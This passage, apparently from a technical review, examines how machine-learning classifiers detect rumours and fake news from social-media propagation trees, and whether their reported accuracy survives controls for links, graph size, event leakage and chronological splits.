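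In five-fold cross-validation, the top-down network was 72.3% accurate on Twitter15 and 73.7% on Twitter16, about two points better than the bottom-up one. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the bottom-up network compressing the whole conversation into the state of a single post. The tree kernel scored 66.7% and 66.2% in this test, well below its results the year before, probably because it no longer had retweets or user data.

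Non-rumours were the only class on which any older classifier beat the top-down network. On Twitter15, the network's F1 score for this class was 0.68, while a classifier using handcrafted features, including user data, scored 0.81 despite a much lower overall accuracy (56.5%). User data may help here because replies to ordinary news are varied and often give little indication of whether it is true, while the account that posted it may be an obvious news source.

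Other systems explicitly classify the stance of each reply. According to Li and colleagues, these include the winning entries in two public rumour-detection contests, in 2017 and 2019. Another approach is to train one network to predict both stance and veracity, with some layers shared between the tasks and others used for only one. In the experiments Li and colleagues describe, this worked better than sharing every layer. A disadvantage is that people must first label the stance of many replies by hand.

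### Processing the users in order

In *Tracing Fake-News Footprints*, Wu and Liu (2018) classified messages using only who spread them and in what order, ignoring the text. People tend to share what fits their interests and beliefs, so messages of the same kind should pass through similar people in similar sequences.

Most users take part in very few cascades, which makes it hard to learn anything about them individually. Wu and Liu's program therefore represents each user as a short list of numbers based on their friendships and communities. Users who share friends and communities get similar lists, so a classifier can make use of users who rarely appear in its training data.

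The program then lists the users in order of time and ignores the links between them. This simplifies the problem, because 10 users can form 10⁸ trees but only about 3.6 million sequences. A recurrent neural network processes the list one user at a time, keeping a memory of those it has already processed, and then produces the label. It works through the list in reverse, so that the original poster, who is probably the most informative user, is the most recent item in its memory.

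The sequence Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev doesn't show whether Dev responded to Ben or to Cara. But a method that uses this order doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden links, because even raw Twitter data include the order of retweets.

A blog review of *Tracing fake news footprints* (2018) reports that the paper's method beat text-based classifiers on a Twitter collection with equal numbers of real and fake news items. Its lead was smaller when sorting news by topic, where the wording is more helpful. This fits the idea that writers of fake news can imitate the wording of real news more easily than they can choose who will share their stories.

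A similar model by Yang Liu and Yi-Fang Wu processes the characteristics of the users along the path. In later tests by other researchers, it was 91.6% accurate on the Weibo dataset, which has two classes, but only 47.7% accurate on Twitter15, which has four. User data can thus be almost enough to classify messages in one dataset but of limited use in another.

### One layer of a graph neural network, by hand

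A recursive network has to work through a tree one level at a time. A graph neural network updates all posts at once, each from its immediate neighbours, and repeats this for a small number of layers. *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019) was an early application of this family of methods to the problem. The version that became standard is graph convolution, in which one layer calculates

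H′ = σ(Â H W)

H is a table with one row of features per post, and H′ is the updated table. W contains weights that the network learns in training. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Â contains the links. For two linked posts i and j, its entry is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of links that post i has, plus one for a link to itself. For a post and itself, the entry is 1/dᵢ. Without this scaling, posts with many neighbours would get very large feature values.

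The conversation between Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev can serve as an example. Let each post have two features, one for words of denial and one for words of agreement. Ana's post is then (0, 0), Ben's is (1, 0), and Cara's and Dev's are both (0, 1). Ana has links to Ben and Cara, and Ben also has a link to Dev, so d is 3 for Ana and Ben and 2 for Cara and Dev. Multiplying H by Â gives:

- Ana: 0.333 × (0, 0) + 0.333 × (1, 0) + 0.408 × (0, 1) = (0.333, 0.408)
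- Ben: 0.333 × (1, 0) + 0.333 × (0, 0) + 0.408 × (0, 1) = (0.333, 0.408)
- Cara: 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.408 × (0, 0) = (0, 0.5)
- Dev: 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.408 × (1, 0) = (0.408, 0.5)

Suppose the network has learned the weights 2 for denial and −1 for agreement. Ana and Ben get 0.26 each, Cara gets −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0, and Dev gets 0.32. Cara and Dev used the same words, but the layer gives them different values because Dev was agreeing with a denial. A second layer would bring information from Dev's post to Ana's, which is two steps away.

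The layer also fails to distinguish a post from its neighbours, or a parent from a reply. In the example, Ana and Ben have the same value, although one made the claim and the other denied it, because in both cases the post and its neighbours together contain one denial and one agreement.

### Running the network in both directions

Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, addressed this with a model called Bi-GCN. It runs two graph-convolution networks on the same tree. In the top-down network, each post combines its own features with those of its parent. In the bottom-up network, it combines them with those of its direct responses. The scaling works as before, except that dᵢ counts only the links that post i uses in that direction. With the same features and weights as above, one layer gives:

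| Post | Features | Both ways at once | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (claim) | (0, 0) | 0.26 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ben (denies Ana's claim) | (1, 0) | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Cara (agrees with Ana) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev (agrees with Ben) | (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |

The top-down network now separates Ana from Ben, and Dev from Cara. In the real model, each direction has two layers and its own weights. The features are tf-idf scores for 5,000 words. A word's score is high if the word is frequent in a post but rare elsewhere.

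After each layer, Bi-GCN attaches the root's numbers from the previous stage to every post, a step Bian and colleagues call root feature enhancement. Finally, the model averages the numbers of all posts in each direction, joins the two averages and converts the result into a probability for each class. In the example, without the root's numbers, the averages are 0.38 top-down and 0.13 bottom-up. To keep the model from memorising particular trees, the researchers removed a random 20% of the links in each round of training.

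The root's numbers have a large influence on the result. They are the same for every post, so averaging does not dilute them, however many posts the tree contains. Each layer produces 64 numbers per post, and the final description has 256, half of which come directly from the root's state after the first layer. In the top-down network, the root has no parent, so its 64 numbers depend only on the words of the original post. A quarter of the description the model uses to choose a label therefore contains no information about the path.

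Removing this step lowered the accuracy of every version that Bian and colleagues tested. Using both directions worked better than using one, but using one direction was not always better than ignoring direction. The table shows Bi-GCN's scores with those of its predecessors, along with a later test that used the same kind of word features, from *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025).

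| Model | Test method | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree kernel (2017) | Three-fold cross-validation | 75.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Top-down recursive network (2018) | Five-fold cross-validation | 72.3% | 73.7% | 90.8% |
| Bi-GCN (2020) | Random five-fold cross-validation | 88.6% | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Bi-GCN, in the 2025 test | Split not stated | 81.8% | 84.7% | 93.1% |

Bi-GCN's lead of about 14 points on the Twitter datasets was a big advance in 2020, but its scores were three to seven points lower in the 2025 test. Bian and colleagues had stopped training once the model no longer improved on held-out data. Cui and colleagues consider results from this method unstable, so they trained for a fixed 100 rounds and averaged the scores from the last ten. Their copy of Twitter15 also has much smaller trees, averaging about 31 posts. Either change could explain the drop, so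 scores from different papers are not directly comparable even when the model and dataset name are the same.

### Adding the timing

Bi-GCN's only information about time is the direction of the links, so it can't distinguish a tree that grew in an hour from one that grew over a month if the posts and links are the same. The tree kernel compares delays, and a sequence model receives the order of events but not necessarily the time between them. *Enhancing Rumor Detection in Social Media Using Dynamic Propagation Structures* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts each tree into 20-minute slices.

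For each slice, their program records three things about every level of the tree: the number of new posts, the proportion of plain retweets to reposts with comments, and the number of posts relative to the neighbouring level. A recurrent network processes the slices both forwards and backwards. The program then uses a technique called attention to weight each slice by how informative it seems. If three slices get relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A separate network processes the text of the replies in chronological order, and the program combines the two results.

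Wang and colleagues argue that the way a tree grows can distinguish rumours from other messages even when the finished trees look alike. In five-fold cross-validation, their model was 94.3% accurate on Weibo and 83.6% accurate on a Twitter collection with two classes, compared with 93.3% and 79.7% for the best text-only model. The researchers suggest that the gain may be larger on Twitter because users had deleted some of the tweets, which left the text incomplete but the record of the tree intact.

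Short slices suit the beginning of a cascade better than its full duration. The average Weibo event in this dataset lasts about 2,460 hours, or some 7,400 slices, most of which would be empty.

### Users' past posts and uncertain links

UPFD, a 2021 model by Dou, Shu and colleagues, builds on the idea that people share what fits their beliefs. A language model converts what each user posted before sharing the story into numbers, which become that user's node features. UPFD combines these with an encoding of the news text and runs a graph neural network over the tree. It can therefore distinguish a user with few followers and a long history of posts about vaccines from other small accounts, which would be hard for a model that uses follower counts.

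Two other models allow for unreliable links. In ordinary graph convolution, a link is either present or absent. EBGCN (2021) treats the strength of each link as uncertain and estimates it during training. UPSR (2022) builds a revised version of the whole tree and describes uncertain quantities by a mean and a spread instead of a single value. In the earlier example, halving the strength of the link between Ben and Dev reduces Dev's top-down value from 0.50 to 0, because Ben's denial no longer outweighs the words "I agree".

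These models learn which link strengths help to predict the label, and do not recover the true path of a message. A link can represent a real reply and still not help the prediction, for instance when a bot's reply contains no useful information.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection*, tested all of these models on the two FakeNewsNet collections. They used 70% of the articles for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, and averaged five runs:

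| Model | Accuracy, PolitiFact | Accuracy, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain graph convolution | 81.6% | 94.9% |
| UPFD with graph convolution | 83.0% | 95.4% |
| Bi-GCN | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| EBGCN | 89.9% | 96.7% |
| UPSR | 91.5% | 96.9% |

The gains on PolitiFact are smaller than they look. The collection has 314 articles and, judging by the scores, the test set had 62, so each test article accounts for 1.6 points. Adding users' past posts to plain graph convolution raised the score by the equivalent of less than one article. EBGCN beat Bi-GCN by about three articles, but EBGCN's own score varied by three points between runs. On GossipCop, which has over a thousand test articles, all five models scored within two points of each other. GossipCop's labels also partly reflect an article's source, which user histories could help identify.

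Lingwei Wei, a co-author of the comparison, was also first author of the EBGCN and UPSR papers, so the researchers were not neutral either.

### Language models trained on conversation trees

Most graph models take the text features as given. Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that replacing simple word counts with a language model trained on large amounts of text made surprisingly little difference. With Bi-GCN, the language model BERT did no better on the Twitter datasets than word2vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

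Cui and colleagues offer several explanations. General language models learn mostly from books and websites, whose long, formal texts differ from posts full of slang and emojis. They also learn how the sentences of a document fit together, not how one person's post responds to another's. The researchers therefore continued the training on about 200,000 Twitter conversations without veracity labels. For each pair of posts in a conversation, the language model had to predict three relations:

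- **Root:** is one of the posts the root of the tree that contains the other?
- **Branch:** do the two posts belong to the same line of replies?
- **Parent:** is one of them a direct response to the other?

The answers are yes, yes and no for Ana and Dev; no, yes and yes for Ben and Dev; and no to all three for Cara and Dev. They come from the platform's records, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

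In the published formulas, all three predictions depend on the same similarity between the encodings of two posts. This similarity can't be high for one prediction and low for another, so at best it matches the average of the three correct answers. That average is 1 for the root and a direct reply to it, 2/3 for Ana and Dev or for Ben and Dev, and 0 for posts on different branches. In effect, the language model learns to give similar encodings to posts that are close together in a conversation.

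The researchers used this method on existing language models and on their own, SoLM, which they had first trained on 2.8 billion tweets. The table shows Bi-GCN's accuracy with different text features, except for PHEME, where it shows macro F1.

| Text features | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf-idf | 81.8% | 84.7% | 66.7% |
| word2vec | 84.4% | 88.0% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 83.5% | 87.9% | 70.3% |
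| SoLM before training on conversations | 85.0% | 87.3% | 70.8% |
| SoLM after training on conversations | 86.6% | 89.2% | 73.2% |
| SoLM alone, without Bi-GCN | 82.6% | 83.9% | 67.4% |

Training on conversations added about two points. Some of this gain may come from the extra text rather than the relations, because the 2.8 billion tweets included no replies and SoLM was first trained on replies in the second stage. But the relations probably contributed too, since leaving out any one of the three lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points, with the smallest losses for the branch relation.

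The last row comes from a simple classifier that pools SoLM's encodings of all the posts and does not use the links. It performed slightly better than Bi-GCN with tf-idf on Twitter15 and PHEME, and slightly worse on Twitter16. A classifier with good text features can therefore perform about as well as a graph network with poor text features, even without the links.

The best results came from adding the same training to RAGCL, the model from *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*. Depending on the language model, it reached up to 87.8% on Twitter15, 92.3% on Twitter16 and 96.9% on Weibo. The largest language models in these experiments had seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones could do. The method also takes fairly little computing power. Training SoLM from scratch took eight powerful graphics processors two weeks, but adding the conversation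 stage to an existing model of BERT's size took one processor one day.

### Learning from text and sharing patterns separately

Chen and colleagues designed their own model, PSS-TL, out of concern that errors in the text and links can make each other worse. A graph network passes the features of a misspelled or irrelevant reply to neighbouring posts, and a false link passes good features to the wrong post. They therefore train two "teacher" models separately and use them to guide a third, the "student".

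The content teacher uses only the text of the news article. The propagation teacher uses no text. Its graph links the articles in the collection to each other and is not a propagation tree. To find the strength of the link between two articles, multiply the number of times each user engaged with one by the number of times they engaged with the other, then add up the results, so only users who engaged with both articles add to it. If Ben shared one article twice and another once, and Cara shared only the first, once, the link has a strength of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. During training, the propagation teacher learns to strengthen links between articles with the same label and weaken the others.

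The student model first runs a graph network on each article's own propagation tree, then spreads the results along the links between articles. It is trained both to predict the correct labels and to agree with the two teacher models, a technique called knowledge distillation.

In the same test as the earlier models, PSS-TL had an accuracy of 93.2% on PolitiFact and 97.7% on GossipCop. On PolitiFact, it classified about one more article correctly than UPSR. DECOR, a 2023 model that also links articles by their users, had already reached 97.2% on GossipCop. Removing the propagation teacher lowered PSS-TL's accuracy by 1.3 points on PolitiFact and 0.5 on GossipCop, and removing the content teacher lowered it by 2.9 and 0.3. When the researchers hid some of the text features and links, PSS-TL's accuracy fell less than that of the other models.

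The best-performing settings also hint at which information matters. For matching the teachers' predictions, the student did best with 80% of the weight on the content teacher for PolitiFact and 90% for GossipCop. For shaping the student's internal representation of articles, the propagation teacher was more useful on GossipCop, where it got 80% of the weight, than on PolitiFact, where it got 30%.

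Much of what PSS-TL calls propagation structure therefore shows which articles have the same audience, not how one message travelled. This can help when the same people repeatedly share false stories. But an article shared only by users who are new to the collection has no links to other articles, so the student model has to classify it from its text and its own tree.

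## Do these classifiers use the path, or other cues in the data?

On the two FakeNewsNet collections, graph neural networks get most of their accuracy from the text and users in each graph and little from the links. In the most direct test, Karn and Jensen trained five networks on altered copies of the data and found that random links worked about as well as the original ones.

Karn and Jensen's graphs come from *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (Dou, Shu and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced UPFD. Every node except the article is a user who shared it. Karn and Jensen describe the node features as encodings of posts. But the users' text features encode their past tweets, as in UPFD, according to *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.upfd* from PyTorch Geometric, a software library that distributes the data. Dou and colleagues collected each account's 200 most recent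 tweets, some of which may postdate the story. An average GossipCop graph has 57 users, so its features can draw on more than 11,000 tweets. A model can learn a lot about an article's audience from these features without using any of the graph's links.

### Five graph networks and a model without links

Karn and Jensen's baseline was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network. It averages the features of all nodes in a graph and predicts a label from the average, so it has no information about which nodes are linked or which one is the article. The table shows accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation, with 95% confidence intervals.

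| Model | How it combines nodes | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Averages all nodes, ignores links | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |
| GCN (graph convolution) | Fixed weights for neighbours | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GraphSAGE | Averages a sample of neighbours | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GAT | Learned weights for neighbours | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GNNCL | Merges nodes into clusters in stages | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
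| GCNFN | Learned weights, with text features added separately | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |

On GossipCop, four of the five networks scored within one point of the MLP. GCNFN did better, but its lead may not come from the links. It also has separate access to text features, whereas the article is only one of about 58 nodes in the MLP's average.

In their text, Karn and Jensen report MLP accuracies of 93.87% on GossipCop and 80.93% on PolitiFact, both higher than in their table. The higher figures fit better with their conclusion that the MLP often comes within one or two points of the graph networks, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the table, GCNFN leads the MLP by 5.3 points on GossipCop and 8.4 on PolitiFact, and the two intervals for GossipCop do not overlap.

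Other comparisons also depend on the baseline. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) reports 96.2% accuracy on GossipCop for a classifier that uses only the article's text, above GCN (95.7%) and just below UPFD (96.5%). Dou and colleagues, who trained on only 20% of the articles, reported 85.8% for a similar text-only classifier. A graph network with 96% accuracy would beat the weaker baseline by about 10 percentage points but would not beat the stronger one.

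### Random links and shuffled features

To test the links more directly, Karn and Jensen rewired them at random. The nodes, their features and the article's label stayed the same, but a user who had shared the article from Ben might now be linked to Cara. They then trained the models on the rewired graphs. Accuracy was above 90% on GossipCop and well above 70% for most models on PolitiFact, much as with the original links.

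In the opposite test, they kept the links and shuffled the node features across the whole collection, so each node got the features of a random node, usually from another graph. Most models did much worse. On GossipCop, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance, which is 50% in this balanced collection, but GCN and GNNCL still scored about 80%.

Karn and Jensen suspect that these two models were using the size or density of the graphs, which they found correlated with the labels. In a tree, size and density give the same information, because n nodes always have n − 1 links, so the density is 2/n.

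GCN may pick up size through the way it scales its inputs. In a star of n nodes that all have the feature value 1, a graph-convolution layer gives each outer node the value 1/2 + 1/√(2n) before any learned weights are applied. That value is 0.72 in a star of 10 nodes and 0.55 in a star of 200. GAT and GraphSAGE take averages whose weights add up to 1, so the outer nodes keep the value 1 in both stars. This explanation fits the results, but training a classifier on size alone would be a better test. Karn and Jensen mention leftover patterns in the features as another possible cause.

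The number of tweets per story differs by label in the larger FakeNewsNet collection. The counts in *Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) work out to about 101 tweets per fake gossip story and 52 per real one. For political stories the pattern is reversed, with about 361 tweets per fake story and 879 per real one. *Challenges in Pre-Training Graph Neural Networks for Context-Based Fake News Detection* (2024) reports that the number of retweets had a comparatively strong influence on classification.

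The smaller version that Karn and Jensen used may differ. In *Enhancing Fake-News Detection with Node-Level Topological Features*, Xu (2025) found that fake and real GossipCop graphs in this version were similar in size, while fake PolitiFact graphs were larger than real ones. Graph size is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the 80% score, and a classifier that relied on it could fail on a different selection of the same stories.

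Two other results seem to show that the classifiers use the links. When Dou and colleagues removed every link from their graphs, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6% on PolitiFact and from 95.5% to 93.9% on GossipCop. But removing all links from a graph-convolution network also removes the information about size that it gets through scaling. Rewiring preserves some of this information, so it is a fairer test of whether the particular links matter.

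The links are also partly guesses. Dou and colleagues linked each user to the followed account that had shared the article most recently or, if the user followed none of the earlier sharers, to the one with the most followers. Any benefit from the links could therefore come from data about followers rather than from the path the article actually took.

Xu added two structural measurements to each node, and the macro F1 score rose from 0.775 to 0.834 on PolitiFact but did not improve on GossipCop. One measurement, the clustering coefficient, is always zero in a tree. The other is a node's number of links divided by n − 1. For a user with one link, it equals 1/(n − 1), which reveals the size of the graph. Xu also changed the type of network and the method of pooling nodes, so the gain may be unrelated to structure.

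### Why shallow trees are a poor test

Karn and Jensen report that more than 75% of the nodes are one step from the root, which represents the article. By their own averages, however, the root is linked to 77% of the other nodes in GossipCop graphs and 61% in PolitiFact graphs. In a graph of average size, about 13 of 57 users in GossipCop and about 50 of 130 in PolitiFact are therefore more than one step from the article.

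In a perfect star, where every user links directly to the article, the links show only which node is the article and how many users there are. A graph network mixes each user's features with the article's, and the article's features with those of all the users. Averaging the results gives a blend of the article and its typical user, which a model without links can calculate from the same features. Links can add more only where the tree branches further, for instance where one user agrees with another user's denial instead of the original claim.

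A tie between the MLP and the graph networks on such trees therefore shows only that these collections offer little opportunity to benefit from links, which may still help elsewhere. The argument is stronger for GossipCop than for PolitiFact, whose trees have more branches. PolitiFact's main weakness is its small size. With only about 31 articles in each of the ten test sets, a real benefit of several points could go unnoticed.

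Karn and Jensen also had to rule out that their networks were simply unable to learn from structure. They generated artificial graphs of two classes, stars and cliques (graphs in which nearly every node is linked to every other), and varied the quality of the node features:

- **Informative features.** All models, including the MLP, were almost perfect. After shuffling the features, the MLP fell to chance while the graph networks remained fairly stable.
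- **Features with 20% noise.** The graph networks did better than the MLP.
- **Pure noise.** The MLP was at chance, and the graph networks did much better, with GAT the most accurate.

The networks can therefore use links when the difference is large and the features are weak. But telling a star from a clique is far easier than telling two propagation trees apart. A ten-node star has nine links and a ten-node clique has 45, whereas every ten-node tree has nine. A better control would use artificial trees of equal size that differ only in how they branch.

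### Graphs of similar texts

*Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. It tested older, simpler graph networks on seven datasets in English, Indonesian and Polish. The best graph network beat every baseline on every dataset, with F1 scores about 11 to 25 points higher than the MLP's. It ran about as fast as the MLP, taking 16.2 milliseconds on the largest dataset, WELFake, compared with the MLP's 15.6.

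But each node in these graphs is a text, such as an article or a headline, and its features are tf-idf scores for up to 5,000 words. The program links each text to the two or five texts with the most similar scores. The graphs contain no shares, replies or users. The baselines (logistic regression, a support vector machine and an MLP) get the same word scores for the text they classify, but nothing about its neighbours. The comparison therefore tests whether using similar texts helps classification, and provides no evidence about propagation trees.

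The baseline scores look unreliable. On the Kaggle dataset, the MLP had an F1 score of 73.2% with a standard deviation of 32.0 points, compared with 96.8% and 0.2 points for GraphSAGE. On all seven datasets, the baselines' standard deviations are between 41% and 44% of their means, as would be expected if about one run in six had failed and scored close to zero. In that case, the MLP's successful runs on Kaggle would have averaged about 87%, and the gap would be roughly 10 points instead of 24. Kuntur and colleagues' main comparison also favours the graph networks because it reports only the best one for each dataset.

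### Learning from the few branches

Chaoqun Cui and Caiyan Jia had already pointed out in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* that the standard rumour trees are shallow, and they designed a training method for shallow trees. They measured four labelled datasets and two unlabelled collections, UWeibo and UTwitter, which each have more than 200,000 trees. DRWeibo is a labelled Weibo dataset of 6,037 messages.

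| Dataset | Average replies | One step from root | Two steps | Farther | Direct replies that got a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 804 | 65% | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| DRWeibo | 62 | 78% | 18% | 4% | 6% |
| Twitter15 | 50 | 71% | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| Twitter16 | 49 | 64% | 12% | 23% | 11% |
| UWeibo | 51 | 72% | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| UTwitter | 83 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 16% |

An average Twitter15 tree has about 36 direct replies, and only four of them get any response. Nearly all the discussion between users takes place under those four. When Cui and Jia removed unanswered direct replies from the trees, Bi-GCN's accuracy stayed steady or improved slightly.

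Their method, RAGCL, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar encodings to altered copies of the same item. The alterations mostly spare the branches where users respond to each other:

1. Score every post by its centrality, a measure of how important its position in the tree is. One option is betweenness, the number of shortest paths that pass through the post. Another is PageRank, in which a post gains importance from the posts that respond to it.
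2. Turn the scores into probabilities of removal. If s is the logarithm of a post's score, the probability is p × (s_max − s) / (s_max − s_mean), where p sets the overall rate. With p = 0.2 and three posts whose values of s are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.4.
3. Make two altered copies of the tree, using two of three operations: removing posts, replacing their features with zeros, or removing links. A link's importance is the average of the scores of the posts it joins. The root is never removed or blanked, but for this calculation it gets the lowest score in the tree, because otherwise every link to an unanswered reply would look important.
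4. Encode both copies with a graph-convolution network. The training penalty is lower when copies of the same tree have similar encodings and copies of different trees have dissimilar ones.
5. Add this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual penalty for wrong labels.

In the conversation from the previous section, Ben and Cara answer Ana, and Dev answers Ben. Cara's unanswered reply is more likely to disappear than Ben's. Dev's is too, because Cui and Jia assume that later replies mostly elaborate on the post they answer.

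The table compares accuracy with and without these steps, averaged over ten random splits.

| Training method | Weibo | DRWeibo | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution only | 92.7% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| With random removal and blanking of posts | 94.0% | 86.1% | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| With removal and blanking guided by centrality | 95.3% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| Best version of RAGCL | 96.2% | 89.4% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
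| Best competing model | 94.8% | 87.8% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Using centrality instead of random choice improved Cui and Jia's results by one to three points, which is some evidence that the tree contains useful information. Their model beat the best competing model by one to two points, but they chose the best combination of centrality measure and operations for each dataset, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

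They did not test a model without links. Posts that get responses may contain more informative text, in which case the tree helps to select good posts but the model doesn't need the links between them. Keeping the selected posts and rewiring their links would show whether the links also help.

### Control experiments for claims about structure

Researchers who work on graph networks in general have developed controls that apply equally well to propagation trees. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses four of them side by side: a random graph with the same number of links, an MLP, random noise as features, and shuffled features. A paper that credits the path for its accuracy needs at least the following experiments:

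- **A strong baseline without links.** It should have the same features as the graph network, with the root's features separate from the average of the others, and researchers should tune it just as carefully. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024), careful tuning of MLPs greatly improved on published baselines for five of seven common datasets, with up to 70% fewer errors.
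- **Rewired links.** Replacing each tree with a random one of the same size tests the whole shape. A stricter version moves posts to new parents at the same distance from the root. If Dev's reply moves from Ben to Cara, the size, depth and maximum breadth stay the same, and only the information about who answered whom changes.
- **Uninformative features.** If a network still beats chance when its features are noise, it must be using the links, the size or both.
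- **Controls for size.** Researchers can train a classifier on the number of posts alone, and compare true and false trees of equal size.
- **Repeated runs with a test of significance.** This is essential for a collection as small as PolitiFact.

Researchers should train a new model for each altered version of the data. If they instead train on real links and test on random ones, a drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the links, but not that the links made it better. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) found that graph networks tend to use links even when ignoring them would work better. It also proved that unlimited training data does not guarantee that a network will learn to ignore irrelevant links.

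*Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that different ways of making features less informative had highly correlated effects, as did different ways of breaking graphs apart. One good test of each kind is therefore more useful than three tests that remove links in different ways.

Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, applied such controls to 13 popular graph datasets, none of them about misinformation. They tuned models separately for each altered version, ran the best ones 100 times and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. For a dataset to pass, models had to do better on the original than on versions with altered links or altered features. Only three of the 13 passed fully. On one collection of Reddit interactions, the models did significantly better with random links than with the real ones.

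## Do the classifiers still work on new events, later messages and other datasets?

Most of the high scores in this field come from tests on messages about the same events as the training data. When researchers test on events that are absent from the training data, accuracy on the four-class datasets Twitter15 and Twitter16 drops from as much as 90% to below 45%. Random guessing would score about 25%. The drop occurs both in classifiers that use only text and in those that also use the propagation tree. Methods designed for unseen events recover part of the loss, but some of that recovery may come from other regularities in the datasets.

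### How a random split leaks answers

Suppose a researcher has 12 tweets about four events:

| Event | Tweets | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge closes for repairs | 3 | True |
| A shark swims along a flooded street | 3 | False |
| A singer cancels a tour | 3 | True |
| An airline gives away free tickets | 3 | False |

A program that can't judge truth at all could still learn to label tweets containing "bridge" or "singer" true and those containing "shark" or "airline" false. If the researcher picks four of the twelve tweets at random for testing, the chance that the training set includes another tweet about the same event as a given test tweet is 1 − (3/11 × 2/10), or about 95%. The program labels those test tweets correctly and guesses the rest, so its expected accuracy is about 97%. If the researcher instead holds out all three tweets about the singer, the program has to guess, and its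 expected accuracy is 50%.

This is called leakage. It can affect propagation trees too, because replies often name the event and the same people may respond to several tweets about it.

Twitter15 has much the same problem. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, count 298 events among its 1,490 tweets. The largest is the death of the actor Paul Walker, with 80 tweets. All 80 are labeled "true", and 78 contain his name. In both Twitter15 and Twitter16, events with more than five tweets account for over 70% of the data.

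Text classifiers rely on words that occur mostly in true or mostly in false tweets. Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, found that "Obama" appeared almost only in false tweets in both the Twitter15 and Twitter16 datasets, while "Paul" was associated with true ones in Twitter15 and "Sydney" with true ones in Twitter16. They then reversed the meaning of the tweets containing these words and changed the labels to match. BERT, trained on the original tweets, was less accurate on the changed ones. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on Twitter15 and from 91% to 69% on Twitter16.

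### Testing on later messages

In *It's about Time*, Mu and colleagues compared random splits with chronological ones on four datasets. They used three classifiers that saw only the text of the original post: logistic regression on word counts, BERT, and a similar language model (BERTweet for English, ERNIE for Chinese). In Twitter16 and Weibo, the two classes come from different periods, so a single cut-off date would not leave both classes on each side. They therefore sorted each class by date separately, then trained on its oldest messages and tested on its newest. The table shows macro F1 with a random split, then on later messages.

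| Dataset | Logistic regression | BERT | BERTweet or ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 85.0 → 41.4 | 87.9 → 52.8 | 90.4 → 55.2 |
| Twitter16 | 89.3 → 48.7 | 91.5 → 47.2 | 89.3 → 45.1 |
| PHEME | 80.9 → 63.5 | 84.8 → 75.7 | 85.0 → 71.0 |
| Weibo | 90.1 → 77.9 | 91.2 → 87.5 | 92.5 → 88.5 |

Guessing between two classes gives a score of about 50, so the classifiers were close to useless on later tweets from the two smaller datasets. The PHEME task was only to separate rumours from non-rumours.

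Mu and colleagues attribute the losses to temporal concept drift, meaning that topics change over time. They also counted test posts that were within 20 single-character edits of a training post. In Twitter15, these near-copies made up 23% of the test set with a random split and 2% with a chronological one. BERT correctly labelled all 35 near-copies in the random test set.

But near-copies explain only a small part of the gap. Without them, BERT's accuracy on the random test set would still be 89% (102 of 114), compared with 57% on later tweets. Most of the gap probably comes from looser overlap, such as differently worded tweets about the same event.

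Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, extended the comparison to Bi-GCN, which uses the text of the posts and the reply tree. They also reversed the chronological split, training on the newest messages and testing on the oldest.

| Bi-GCN accuracy | Random split | Tested on later messages | Tested on earlier messages |
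|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Twitter16 | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| Weibo | 89.2% | 84.3% | 76.2% |

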